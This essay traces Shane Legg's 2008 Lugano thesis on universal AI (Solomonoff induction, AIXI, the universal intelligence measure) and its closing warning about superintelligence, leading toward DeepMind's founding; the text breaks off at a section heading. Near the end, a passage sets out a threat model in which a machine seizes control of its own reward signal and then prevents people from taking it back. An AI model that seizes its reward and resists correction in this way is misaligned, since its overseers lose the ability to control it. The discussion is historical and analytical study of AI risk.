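# From Shane Legg's Lugano thesis on machine superintelligence to the founding of DeepMind

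## Universal artificial intelligence, IDSIA and Legg's early career

DeepMind is an AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 to build general AI. Google bought it in 2014. Legg had defended his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, at the University of Lugano in Switzerland in June 2008. The thesis works within a mathematical theory of ideal agents and ends with a warning about superintelligence, meaning machines whose general intelligence far exceeds any human's. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he used to raise the risks of advanced AI with job applicants at DeepMind to see how they reacted, and that "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers".

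It is unclear whether DeepMind's early concern with safety came from Legg's time in Lugano. He may have already had these worries when he moved to Switzerland, or picked them up from people with no connection to Lugano. His co-founders and investors may also have had their own reasons for caring about safety.

"Safety orientation" here means a lab's concern with dangers from advanced AI, and there are four kinds of evidence for it. The first is what the founders said they believed in dated talks, posts and interviews. The second is what they wrote in their founding plans and told investors, who may not have wanted to hear about safety. The third is binding commitments, which are stronger evidence because a contract can still bind a company after its commitments become inconvenient. The fourth is whether the lab paid researchers to work on safety, and what they published. Any of these can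 be strong without Lugano having had any influence, so it helps to start with what DeepMind's founders could have learned there.

### Solomonoff induction and Kolmogorov complexity

Universal artificial intelligence is the mathematical theory of agents that learn to act well in any computable environment, given unlimited computation. Its main author is the German computer scientist Marcus Hutter, Legg's doctoral supervisor. In his lecture slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter describes the approach as top-down. It first seeks a mathematical definition of general intelligence and only later considers how much computation it requires, rather than working upwards from programs for tasks such as chess or translation.

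The theory starts with prediction. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, offers the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Nearly everyone expects 9 next. But the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) yields the same four numbers and then 33, and nothing in the data rules it out. Two old principles apply. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the observations; William of Ockham advised preferring the simplest. Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic for revising one's confidence in a hypothesis h after seeing data D:

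P(h | D) = P(D | h) · P(h) / P(D)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis h before any observations. Suppose a coin is either fair, two-headed or two-tailed, and each possibility has a prior probability of 1/3. After four heads in a row, the probability that the coin is fair is 1/17 and that it is two-headed is 16/17. The probability of a fifth head, averaged over the two remaining hypotheses, is 33/34.

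One third each is a sensible prior for three coins. With infinitely many hypotheses, equal shares are impossible, and statisticians have long argued over what to put in their place. In the 1960s the American Ray Solomonoff found a prior that covers everything a computer can express. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

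M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summing over all programs p whose output begins with x

The length of the program in bits is ℓ(p), and each extra bit halves its weight. A program that prints 1s forever takes a single line of code. Legg estimates that one that prints the digits of π would be at least ten times as long, so the digits of π start with a far smaller probability. Solomonoff induction uses this quantitative form of Occam's razor to make predictions. It weights every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity and updates those weights with Bayes' rule.

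The same idea also gives a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Switching from one universal machine to another changes K(x) by at most a constant, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed number of extra bits. The measure is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, but *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, a memorial article, credits Solomonoff with introducing it earlier, as a by-product of his work on inductive reasoning.

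With K in hand one can write the prior another way, as a weighted mixture of probability distributions ν:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

The two versions agree up to a constant factor, and the second shows why the method works. The sum includes whatever computable process μ generates the data, with a weight of 2^(−K(μ)). The mixture therefore always gives the data at least that fraction of the probability that μ gives it. From this Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the predictor's total expected squared error over an infinite sequence is at most (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ), or roughly 0.35 times the complexity of the source. If the process takes 100 bits to describe, the total is at most about 35, however long it runs. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend the method as a formal account of inductive reasoning itself, a long-standing problem in philosophy.

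### From prediction to action: AIXI

A predictor of this kind observes but does not act. To get an agent that acts, Hutter used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of Legg's examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results will do better.

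Which of two agents has earned more reward can depend on when their totals are compared. An agent that earns 0.5 per cycle from the start has 50 after a hundred cycles, while one that explores for ninety cycles at an average of 0.1, and then earns 1 per cycle, has only 19. After a thousand cycles the totals are 500 and 919. The theory therefore gives each cycle a discount factor γ, which sets how much that cycle's reward counts.

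An agent that already knew its environment could find the best action by brute force, searching through every possible future. Real agents do not know their environment. In the late 1990s, by Legg's dating, Hutter made the same move for actions that Solomonoff had made for predictions: he replaced the unknown environment with a mixture of all computable ones, each with its weight for simplicity. The agent that results is AIXI. In cycle t, with h as the history so far and each x standing for an observation together with its reward r, it picks

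aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(xₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) · ξ(xₜ … xₘ | h, aₜ … aₘ)

where the brackets after "max" and Σ show what each ranges over, and the horizon m goes to infinity. The formula is easier to read from the right. The term ξ is the probability of a possible future, given what has happened and what the agent might do. The sum in the round brackets is the discounted reward in that future. Each Σ averages over what the environment might send back, and each "max" assumes that the agent will choose well when its turn comes. The argmax at the front picks the action that starts the best plan.

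Hutter proved that no other agent can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. He also showed that for any class of environments in which some agent can learn to do as well as one that knew the environment from the start, a version of AIXI for that class learns to do so too. These are strong results about AIXI's eventual performance, but much weaker ones about how quickly it learns. If the first choice is between two unmarked doors, one leading to permanent reward and the other to none, AIXI can only guess. If only one of 1,024 buttons gives a reward, ten bits are enough to identify it, but AIXI will press about five hundred wrong ones on average before finding it, and no general agent could do better in either case.

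No computer can run AIXI. Its weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Finding that program requires knowing which shorter candidates would eventually produce the same output, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. One can keep finding shorter programs without ever being sure of having found the shortest. Even if the weights were known, searching through all possible futures would be infeasible. Legg wrote that attempts to turn the theory into practical methods had so far yielded "a mere shadow" of the original, although a later approximation, MC-AIXI, learned some small games.

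For safety, it matters more that the definition has the reward come from outside the agent. AIXI does not choose its goal, and nothing in the formula ties the reward signal to anything people care about; the agent maximises whatever reward it receives. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give a practical reason for this. Experimenters use food to guide a rat because they cannot explain a task to it, and a tester cannot assume that an arbitrary machine will understand instructions either. This is a reasonable way to test ability, but it means the theory describes in great detail how an unboundedly capable agent would pursue a goal and does not specify which goal it ought to have.

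### The universal intelligence measure

If AIXI is the ideal, one can ask how close other agents come. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to an informal one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The universal intelligence measure turns that into a score for an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

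The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, and simpler environments get more weight.

An example with two environments shows how the weighting favors simple ones. Suppose their complexities are 2 and 5 bits, which gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, for a weighted total of 0.228. Agent B scores 0.5 and 1.0, for a total of 0.156. Agent B has the higher unweighted average but a much lower total, because three extra bits of complexity reduce an environment's weight to an eighth. Legg accepted the stranger result that a program that can only learn to continue strings like 0000 and 1111 outranks Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because chess is a complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

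The measure inherits AIXI's incomputability, so a practical test could only estimate it. It also inherits AIXI's reliance on an external reward, so a very high Υ would mean only that an agent is good at getting what it is rewarded for.

### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

A different group of people worked on what goals a very capable machine should have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who never attended college (Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*), gave the name Friendly AI to AI whose design keeps it safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a US non-profit that came to focus on this problem and in 2013 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky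 Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) traces his path from wanting to hasten the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence would transform the world beyond recognition, to expecting disaster from it. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the institute presents him as the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to become more capable. Although the institute was his employer, its description is fair about who set the terms of the subject. When DeepMind's founders later spoke of the dangers of superintelligence, they could have drawn on this group's ideas without any help from the work in Lugano.

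### IDSIA

The Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA) is a not-for-profit research institute near Lugano, run jointly by the university there and the region's university of applied sciences. Jürgen Schmidhuber led its work on neural networks, especially recurrent ones, which can handle sequences such as speech because they feed their earlier states back into themselves. Hutter joined him in 2000 and spent the following years on universal AI, publishing papers from 2001 and a book in 2005. If Legg's dating is right, the first ideas for AIXI slightly predate Hutter's time in Switzerland, but he developed the theory at IDSIA. Solomonoff also had a connection to the institute. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) lists it among his addresses. By December 2007 Hutter had moved to Canberra.

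A doctoral student at IDSIA in those years could learn both from the people who had worked out what an ideal agent would be and from others who were getting neural networks to learn. Neither line of work was about the dangers of AI. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded Legg's research, and he thanked it for supporting "blue-sky research" that many other agencies would not fund.

### Legg before Lugano

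Legg grew up in New Zealand and finished his first degree at the University of Waikato in 1996. He then wrote a master's thesis, *Solomonoff Induction*, dated March 1997, at the University of Auckland under the mathematician Cristian Calude. He had therefore already studied the mathematical root of universal AI before he went to Lugano, and he notes that small parts of his doctoral thesis's introduction to the theory derive from the 1997 text. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, recommends the master's thesis for technical distinctions that an intuitive grasp of the subject tends to blur.

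Before his doctorate, Legg worked for two and a half years as a database programmer and concluded that regular office work was "totally and absolutely not for me", according to Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg*. In the late 1990s he also worked in New York for Webmind, the company of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build machines that could really think.

Legg told TIME that he was working as a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the 1999 book in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that the exponential growth of computing will bring machines up to the human level within a few decades. Legg made his own forecast at the time, even odds by 2028, and has kept to it. According to TIME, he took the idea seriously enough to go back to university, and started his doctorate at IDSIA in 2003. In his thesis, dated June 2008, he refers to four years at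 the institute, which would put his arrival nearer 2004. By this account, he already believed that human-level machines were coming before he began his doctorate, and that belief led him to Lugano.

The term "artificial general intelligence" also predates the doctorate. TIME glosses AGI as an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI under the working title "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm, and in a 2013 MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he complained that it lacked the pizazz of "Artificial Life". But he used it for the book and went on to spread it, and it caught on from there. Legg had come up with the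 term independently, but both men later learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 article on future technologies and their risks.

The evidence for some of these dates is stronger than for others. The master's thesis is a document from the time, and two people who were there agree on the origin of "AGI", give or take a year. The early date of the forecast rests on what Legg told a journalist some twenty years later, and people tend to remember having believed things earlier than they did. Even so, by 2003 he very probably already knew the mathematics of universal prediction, saw general intelligence as a goal for engineers, and was convinced that machines would reach the human level within his working life. At IDSIA he learned to extend the mathematics from prediction to action, which gave him a way to treat a superintelligent machine as a mathematical object. The intelligence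 measure also dates from those years and first appeared in a short paper of 2005. Legg describes its specific formulation as his own, derived from an ordering of agents that Hutter had already defined.

None of the three earlier items is a worry about danger. Kurzweil's book could have given Legg the timetable without alarming him. Legg told Despres that he would like to contribute to AI safety, though he was "not expecting much", but in that interview he already points readers to his doctoral thesis. Yudkowsky is another possible source of the worry, since Hagey credits him with inspiring a DeepMind co-founder. If that was Legg, and if it happened while he was still working in software, then he arrived at IDSIA with the worry as well as the forecast, and Hutter's theory could at most have sharpened that worry.

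## The 2008 thesis and its closing chapter on superintelligence

Legg defended *Machine Super Intelligence* on 17 June 2008, and the University of Lugano accepted it the same day. His supervisor, Hutter, had by then moved to the Australian National University, and Schmidhuber was co-advisor. The other committee members were Fernando Pedone and Matthias Hauswirth of the University of Lugano and Marco Wiering of Utrecht University. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded the research with two grants. The thesis is 190 pages long. The closing discussion takes up fourteen of them, and in little more than two of those Legg discusses whether building intelligent machines is a good idea.

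Legg explains in the preface that most of the chapters grew out of papers he had already published, many of them with Hutter. The closing discussion "is my own", he writes, and had not appeared in print before. The warning at the end of the thesis was therefore Legg's addition as a doctoral student, not an IDSIA position or a product of his joint work with Hutter.

### The technical chapters

Chapter 1 surveys definitions and tests of intelligence, because Legg had noticed that books on AI rarely say what intelligence is. He believed his collection of definitions was the largest in existence. Chapter 2 introduces universal AI to readers who are not mathematicians. Legg observed that AIXI had caught the imagination of people interested in artificial general intelligence, but that some of them were confused about what it was.

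Hutter had proved that universal agents eventually behave optimally in any environment where a general agent can learn to do so, but he had not fully settled which environments those are. In Chapter 3, Legg defines the main classes of environment, proves how they relate to one another, and identifies the ones that qualify. An important case is the ergodic Markov decision process, in which the agent can always return to any state, so no early mistake is permanent. The choice between two unmarked doors is different because the agent cannot go back. In Chapter 4, Legg sets out the universal intelligence measure and responds to its critics.

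The experiments are in chapter 6. Hutter had a collection of handwritten, unpublished derivations, and Legg checked them, picked the most promising learning rule, programmed it and tested it. The rule concerns temporal difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward it can expect from each state s. When it moves from s to a new state s′ and receives a reward r, it corrects the estimate. In the simplest version the correction is

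V(s) ← V(s) + α · (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The bracket holds the difference between what the agent just found and what it expected, and γ discounts later rewards. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and researchers normally must tune it by hand. Hutter's derivation replaces α with a formula that depends on how often the agent has visited each state. The agent makes a larger correction when it knows s′ well and s poorly. Legg reports that the new rule beat the standard algorithm in various settings, starting with a chain of 21 states. The work began as an attempt to make AIXI practical, but Legg concedes that the resulting equations no longer look much like AIXI.

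### What no computable predictor can do

Solomonoff induction can learn any computable sequence, but no computer can run it. Legg asks in chapter 5 how close an actual program could come. He had started with a few short proofs, and his colleague Alexey Chernov encouraged him to develop them into a full paper. Legg called that a turning point in his thesis.

A sequence ω is an endless string of bits that some program can print. A predictor p is a program that reads the bits so far and always returns a guess at the next one. The predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and it learns ω if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

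On these terms, some very complex sequences are easy to learn. If a sequence starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever, its Kolmogorov complexity is about a million, but a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right about every bit after the millionth. A slightly longer program can learn every sequence that eventually repeats, however long and irregular the repeating block. These examples leave open whether a more sophisticated program, still fairly short, could learn every sequence.

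No program can. For any predictor p there is a sequence that p gets wrong at every step:

x₁ = 1 − p(no data), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), …

Suppose a predictor p predicts 0 first and then always predicts that the last bit will repeat. It will be wrong about every bit of the sequence 101010…, even though the pattern is simple. The same method defeats any predictor, because another program can run a copy of it and print the opposite bit. Making the predictions random does not help much, because the other program can estimate which bit p is less likely to predict and print that one, so p does no better than chance.

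The program that prints the troublesome sequence consists of p and a short instruction to flip each answer, so the sequence can be only slightly more complex than p. Legg's main result, Theorem 5.3.3, follows from this. Suppose that p learns every sequence with a complexity of at most n. It does not learn the sequence that defeats it, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. But the complexity of that sequence exceeds p's own by at most a constant c. Therefore

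K(p) > n − c

A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must itself be complex.

Such predictors exist, and Legg describes one whose complexity is only a little over n. It contains a number h, the count of programs up to n bits long that print forever. It runs all programs up to that length side by side until h of them have printed enough bits, then follows one whose output agrees with the data. No fixed method can compute h from n. If one could, the predictor would need to contain only n, which takes about log n bits, and would be far simpler than Theorem 5.3.3 allows.

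Theorem 5.6.1 shows that, for large n, a formal system that proves no falsehoods also cannot prove of any particular predictor p that it learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Legg adapts a later version of the argument by Gregory Chaitin. A program can go through all the system's proofs in order, looking for one that shows that some particular p learns all these sequences. If it finds one, it prints p and stops. The program is short, since it needs only a fixed amount of code and the bits that spell out n. If it ever stopped, it would be a short description of p, so K(p) would be about log n. But K(p) has to be nearly n, which is a contradiction when n is large, so the search never succeeds. Legg estimated that for reasonable choices of formal system the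 barrier appears when n is around 1,000.

A requirement of at least n bits is not much of an obstacle for a real program, since a thousand bits is only 125 characters of text and ordinary software runs to millions of bits. Theorem 5.6.1 prevents anyone from proving, within the chosen system, that a powerful predictor meets this very demanding standard, but it doesn't prevent them from building one. Legg sometimes goes further and writes that such algorithms cannot be discovered through mathematics. His more careful, practical conclusion is that at some point the development of very general predictors "must become mainly an experimental endeavour".

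The sequences behind these results are also practically impossible to compute. A single short predictor can learn any sequence ω whose nth bit some program can print in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large n. At stage n, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and follows the first one, in a fixed order, that matches the data. Any other computable rate of growth would work in place of 2ⁿ, so even a weak limit on computation time removes the theoretical barrier. But the predictor still has to run an exponentially growing number of programs for an exponentially growing time, which makes it useless in practice. Legg concluded that a realistic theory would have to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and that the mathematics would then be much harder.

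### Scaling AIXI down

An agent that chooses actions to gain future reward has to predict that reward, so the limits on predictors apply to agents too. These limits ruled out the most attractive route from AIXI to a working machine, which was to find a short, elegant program nearly as general as AIXI and prove that it worked.

Attempts to scale AIXI down had not gone well by 2008 either. Hutter's AIXItl limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, which makes it computable, but it would still need impossibly vast resources. Another version, by Jan Poland and Hutter, did run. It looked eight moves ahead and learned simple strategies for repeated games between two players with two options each. Legg described this as proof that some scaling down was possible, but added that a useful AI would have to do much more than play such games. AIXI's search through possible futures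 was another obstacle, because the time it takes grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks.

Legg saw two ways forward. Researchers could look for a natural class of sequences that take limited resources to compute, and then for an efficient way to learn them. Or somebody might find a powerful algorithm first, and researchers could then identify the right class from the sequences it handled well. He thought the second was more likely to produce the breakthrough, but had no idea when. For a thesis on universal AI, this is a modest view of the theory's practical prospects. In the abstract, Legg writes that its main use so far had been in the theoretical study of superintelligent machines' properties.

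### Whether superintelligence is possible

Legg opens Chapter 7 by describing how researchers had frowned on talk of human-level machines after the disappointments of earlier decades. The mood was improving, but most still doubted they would live to see one. He wanted to persuade them that superintelligence was important and could be studied scientifically. He argued only that nobody could completely discount the possibility, not that it would happen.

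Legg starts with popular objections. One is that machines can do only what their programmers thought of. He replies that AI programs had already found new designs and beaten their makers at chess and backgammon. Another is that humans have some special ingredient. He replies that people used to say the same about whatever science could not yet explain, and he calls the objection a form of vitalism, the old belief that living things run on a force outside physics.

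The positive argument is that the brain is nowhere near the physical limits. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time could use 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. Its parts are also slow. Legg compares axons, the fibres that carry signals between nerve cells, with the wires on a microchip:

| | Axon | Microchip wire | Advantage of the wire |
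|---|---|---|---|
| Width | about 1 micrometre | 45 nanometres | 20 times thinner |
| Signal speed | up to 75 metres per second | 300 million metres per second | 4 million times faster |
| Signals per second | a few hundred at most | 4 billion | 20 million times more |

The table overstates the wire's signal speed, because 300 million metres per second is the speed of light in a vacuum and signals on a real chip travel more slowly. Legg also allows that one could question the comparison between an electrochemical spike and an electrical pulse. But his conclusion depends on very little of this margin, since he claims only that axons could probably be better by "at least a few orders of magnitude". The comparison supports the claim that if the brain is a machine, then better machines of the same kind are physically possible. Faster wiring would not make a machine intelligent, and Legg adds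 that people might still be unable to design a better machine.

### Three routes to a thinking machine

Legg then considers how someone might build superintelligence. The theoretical approach is closest to his own work, and he says people can do little to estimate its chances of success.

Of the possible routes, Legg discusses brain simulation in the most detail. He argues that a simulation requires only a faithful copy of the brain's basic units and their connections, not an understanding of how thought emerges. Much of the brain is also irrelevant to the purpose because it controls functions such as breathing and hunger. The most important part is the neocortex, the outer layer responsible for vision, language and planning. It has nearly the same six-layered structure throughout, which suggests that the same learning process is at work everywhere. In one experiment, researchers rerouted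 signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the brain's hearing region, which learned to process them.

Two groups were already running simulations on IBM supercomputers. The Blue Brain project in Lausanne said it had accurately modelled a single column of rat cortex. IBM's own researchers had simulated a network the size of a mouse's cortex, with 8 million neurons and 50 billion synapses (the connections between neurons), at a seventh of real-time speed.

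How much computing power would a human cortex need? Legg repeats a rough estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Kurzweil. The cortex has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second:

10¹⁴ × 100 = 10¹⁶ operations per second

The fastest supercomputer in 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, managed 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), a tenth of the estimated 10¹⁶, and engineers were designing machines that would reach 10¹⁶ within a few years. Legg wrote that if the estimate was 100 times too low, the wait would be ten years. That implies that computer speed doubles every eighteen months. He seems to be counting from the arrival of the 10¹⁶ machines, because at that pace computers would take fifteen years to become a thousand times faster than Roadrunner.

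The weak point of the estimate is its assumption that each synapse needs only one operation per signal. Legg reports that researchers who study the molecular machinery of neurons tend to think the true figure is much higher, while some theorists think it could be lower. But a hundredfold error would move the date by only about a decade. Even with a fast enough computer, somebody must still work out what to run on it.

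Legg stayed interested in the brain. By March 2010 he was a postdoctoral researcher in computational neuroscience in London. According to the abstract in the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), a talk he gave that month would offer "useful design insights for artificial general intelligence".

The last route Legg considered was evolution, which had already produced human intelligence but needed billions of years and an entire planet to do it. He thought a computer could take shortcuts. Evolution took about three of its four billion years to reach multicellular life, a stage programmers could skip by giving their agents a ready-made virtual body. Natural selection also rewards reproduction, with intelligence as a by-product, whereas an experimenter could select for intelligence directly. Legg suggested doing this with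 the universal intelligence measure, starting with trivial problems and slowly adding harder ones. The most serious obstacle was computing power, and he wondered whether volunteers might donate computer time, as they did for the search for extraterrestrial life.

Used this way, the intelligence measure would help build a machine as well as test one. Selection would favour agents that are very good at getting rewards, and Legg does not discuss what they would do with their abilities outside the test.

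### The case for preparing early

In the final section Legg asks whether any of this is a good idea. His argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. It is not obvious that every route to machine intelligence will fail, so there is at least a small probability that one succeeds in the foreseeable future.
2. Soon after the first success, people will build a much more powerful machine, and an intelligence explosion will follow.
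3. Humans dominate the earth through intelligence, so a machine that far surpassed them would have an immense impact, good or bad.
4. Societies are slow to work out the ethics of a technology and often begin only when it has already caused problems.
5. If people wait until intelligent machines look imminent, they will therefore have too little time to think.

So serious work on the subject should start now.

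Legg never puts a number on the "small probability". If he already held the forecast he later described to TIME, even odds by 2028, he was arguing from a much weaker premise than the one he believed, which makes sense before an academic committee in a field full of sceptics. But a one per cent chance of an event that decides the future of the species is worth preparing for, while a one-in-a-trillion chance may not be, and "not obvious that it will fail" is consistent with both. Telling them apart requires the evidence about brains and supercomputers, so premise 1 depends far more on the simulation route than on the other two.

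The idea of an intelligence explosion in premise 2 comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whom Legg quotes at length. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

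Good's reasoning suggests that machine intelligence would keep increasing, but not how fast. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress could slow down even as the designers get cleverer. Chapter 5 adds a small reason for caution. If nobody can prove that a given program is a very powerful predictor, a machine working in a formal system cannot prove it either, and would have to test its designs. That need not prevent an explosion, but it might make one slower and more prone to error. Legg does not connect the two chapters himself. His own argument starts with the claim that people who have seen a machine think will pay for a bigger one. This is easier to believe than Good's runaway self-improvement, and it may be enough to support the rest of Legg's argument.

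Premise 3 is hard to dispute if "far surpassed" means what Good meant by it. An entity better than people at science, strategy and persuasion would matter enormously. A machine that was superhuman at only some of these would matter less, and we could not tell how much less from the comparison with humans and animals.

For premise 4, Legg points out that people debated racial and gender equality for centuries and that many places still do not accept either. These examples show that moral change is slow, but they may not support starting the debate early. Equality took so long partly because powerful people benefited from inequality, and an earlier debate would not have removed their interests. If something similar holds for AI, more time to think would help less than Legg hoped.

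Premise 5 depends on how much warning there would be. Legg had argued in the section on routes that breakthroughs are inherently unpredictable, so a sudden theoretical advance could come with no warning. Brain simulation would give more notice, since anyone could watch the models grow from a cortical column to a mouse brain and then to a human brain. Waiting is therefore least dangerous if superintelligence comes through brain simulation, which is also the route that makes premise 1 most plausible.

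Legg's conclusion holds despite these doubts, mostly because he asks for so little. He wants more people to think about the problem, which would have taken little effort in 2008, when hardly anyone was doing so. He does not call for a halt, for regulation or even for caution in research.

### "Power amplifies intention"

Legg does not explain how a superintelligent machine would come to do harm. He mentions "some kind of a nightmare scenario" and notes that science fiction is full of them, but he does not describe one. He comes closest to a mechanism in the last paragraph, where he discusses Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Legg finds the remark too pessimistic. He writes that power is neither good nor evil in itself, but that "power amplifies intention", and that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power.

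Legg does not say whose intention he means, so the chapter leaves open which of two problems to work on. If he means the owner's, the danger is that cruel or careless people will control the machine, and the remedies are law and politics. If he means the machine's, the danger is that its makers give it a goal that differs from what they wanted, and the remedy is technical. Acton was writing about rulers, which suggests the owner, but Legg's interest in Friendly AI, which is about the machine's goals, suggests the machine.

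Legg's quotation from Good's 1965 article stops partway through a sentence. The rest of that sentence adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers at Yudkowsky's institute focused on this condition. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) distinguish a controlled intelligence explosion from an uncontrolled one, and end with recommendations for making the controlled kind more likely.

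The missing explanation is even more striking because Legg had the materials for it in chapter 4. A critic of the intelligence measure might object that the universe does not hand out rewards. Legg agrees that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and that humans do this interpreting inside their heads. But he notes that an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever, like a person taking the "perfect" drug. He says a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that watches the environment and rewards the agent, but for convenience he treats the goal system as part of the environment.

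Another objection is that an agent that cannot choose its own goals is not intelligent. Legg replies that setting a machine's goals for it is probably a good idea, because "we want to be the ones defining what the machine's primary objective is". He also doubts that humans choose their deepest goals rather than inheriting them from evolution.

This suggests a warning. A real machine would be part of the world, unlike AIXI, which the equations place outside it. The machine might find a way to take over whatever delivers its reward, and it would then have a reason to stop people from taking it back. Its makers would have lost control even though they had defined the objective. Legg treats the "perfect" drug as a flaw to avoid when writing a definition, but he does not mention it in chapter 7, where it would have provided a cause for the nightmare.

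### Legg's sources on danger

Most of the people Legg names on the subject come from outside universal AI. Besides Good, he lists Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems; Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford; and Martin Rees, the president of the Royal Society. He calls the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation devoted to the safe development of powerful AI. As a sign that serious people had begun to pay attention, he lists speakers at its 2007 conference, including Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Google's director of research Peter Norvig and the investor Peter Thiel.

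Legg devotes a paragraph to Yudkowsky, the institute's principal research fellow. He says Yudkowsky had written a number of documents, mostly on safety and ethics, and on how he thought Friendly AI should work, but that none had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. This was fair to tell an academic reader, though Legg's own closing chapter had not been through a journal either. Legg evidently took the ideas seriously enough to refer readers to them, while making clear that they lacked the standing of the mathematics in the rest of the thesis.

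Hutter appears in this section only as the theory's author, and Schmidhuber does not appear at all. Legg was not relying on either of them for his reasons to worry, though this does not show that they were unconcerned.

### Does the warning follow from the theory?

The closing chapter's argument for preparing early mostly does not depend on chapters 2 to 6. It draws mainly on neuroscience and hardware for the small probability of superintelligence, on I. J. Good for the intelligence explosion, and on history for the slow progress of ethics. If anything, chapter 5 weakens the first of these premises, because it makes one of the three routes to superintelligence look harder. Legg says in his abstract for the defence that the thesis ends "on a more speculative note".

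The theory does help with premise 3. Legg defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so a superintelligent machine is powerful by definition. He therefore doesn't have to rebut the objection that a very clever machine might remain harmless because it only thinks. But this requires only the informal definition, not AIXI.

Hutter's work gave Legg a possible way to address this worry. Legg wrote that AIXI was the only comprehensive mathematical theory of superintelligence at the time, and that the Singularity Institute listed a paper by Hutter among its core readings. Nick Hay, a doctoral candidate associated with the institute, was exploring whether the theory could help in studying the safety of intelligent machines. Legg hoped that his introduction to the theory in chapter 2 would encourage others to do the same. So by 2008 the two groups knew of each other's work, and Legg was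 proposing to apply Lugano's mathematics to a problem that the Singularity Institute had defined.

### The Singularity Institute's prize

Legg also received a prize bearing the institute's name. The earliest known mention is in *machine super intelligence 31st october* (2009), an announcement dated 15 October for a talk he was to give in London. It states that on completing his PhD he won the "$10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize", along with a postdoctoral grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation. The Oxford Martin School used nearly the same words five months later, so both texts probably reproduce a biography that Legg supplied. They therefore count as one source for the prize amount.

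Neither text dates the award beyond linking it to the completion of the doctorate, which puts it between June 2008 and October 2009. Neither states what the prize was for, though the timing suggests the thesis. "Canadian" could describe the dollars or a Canadian branch of the institute. If the award did follow the doctorate, Legg had written his praise of the institute before he received it. The prize is then good evidence that people around the institute had noticed him by 2009, but it cannot explain how he came to worry about superintelligence.

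## Legg's blog and 2009 London talk on Friendly AI and timelines

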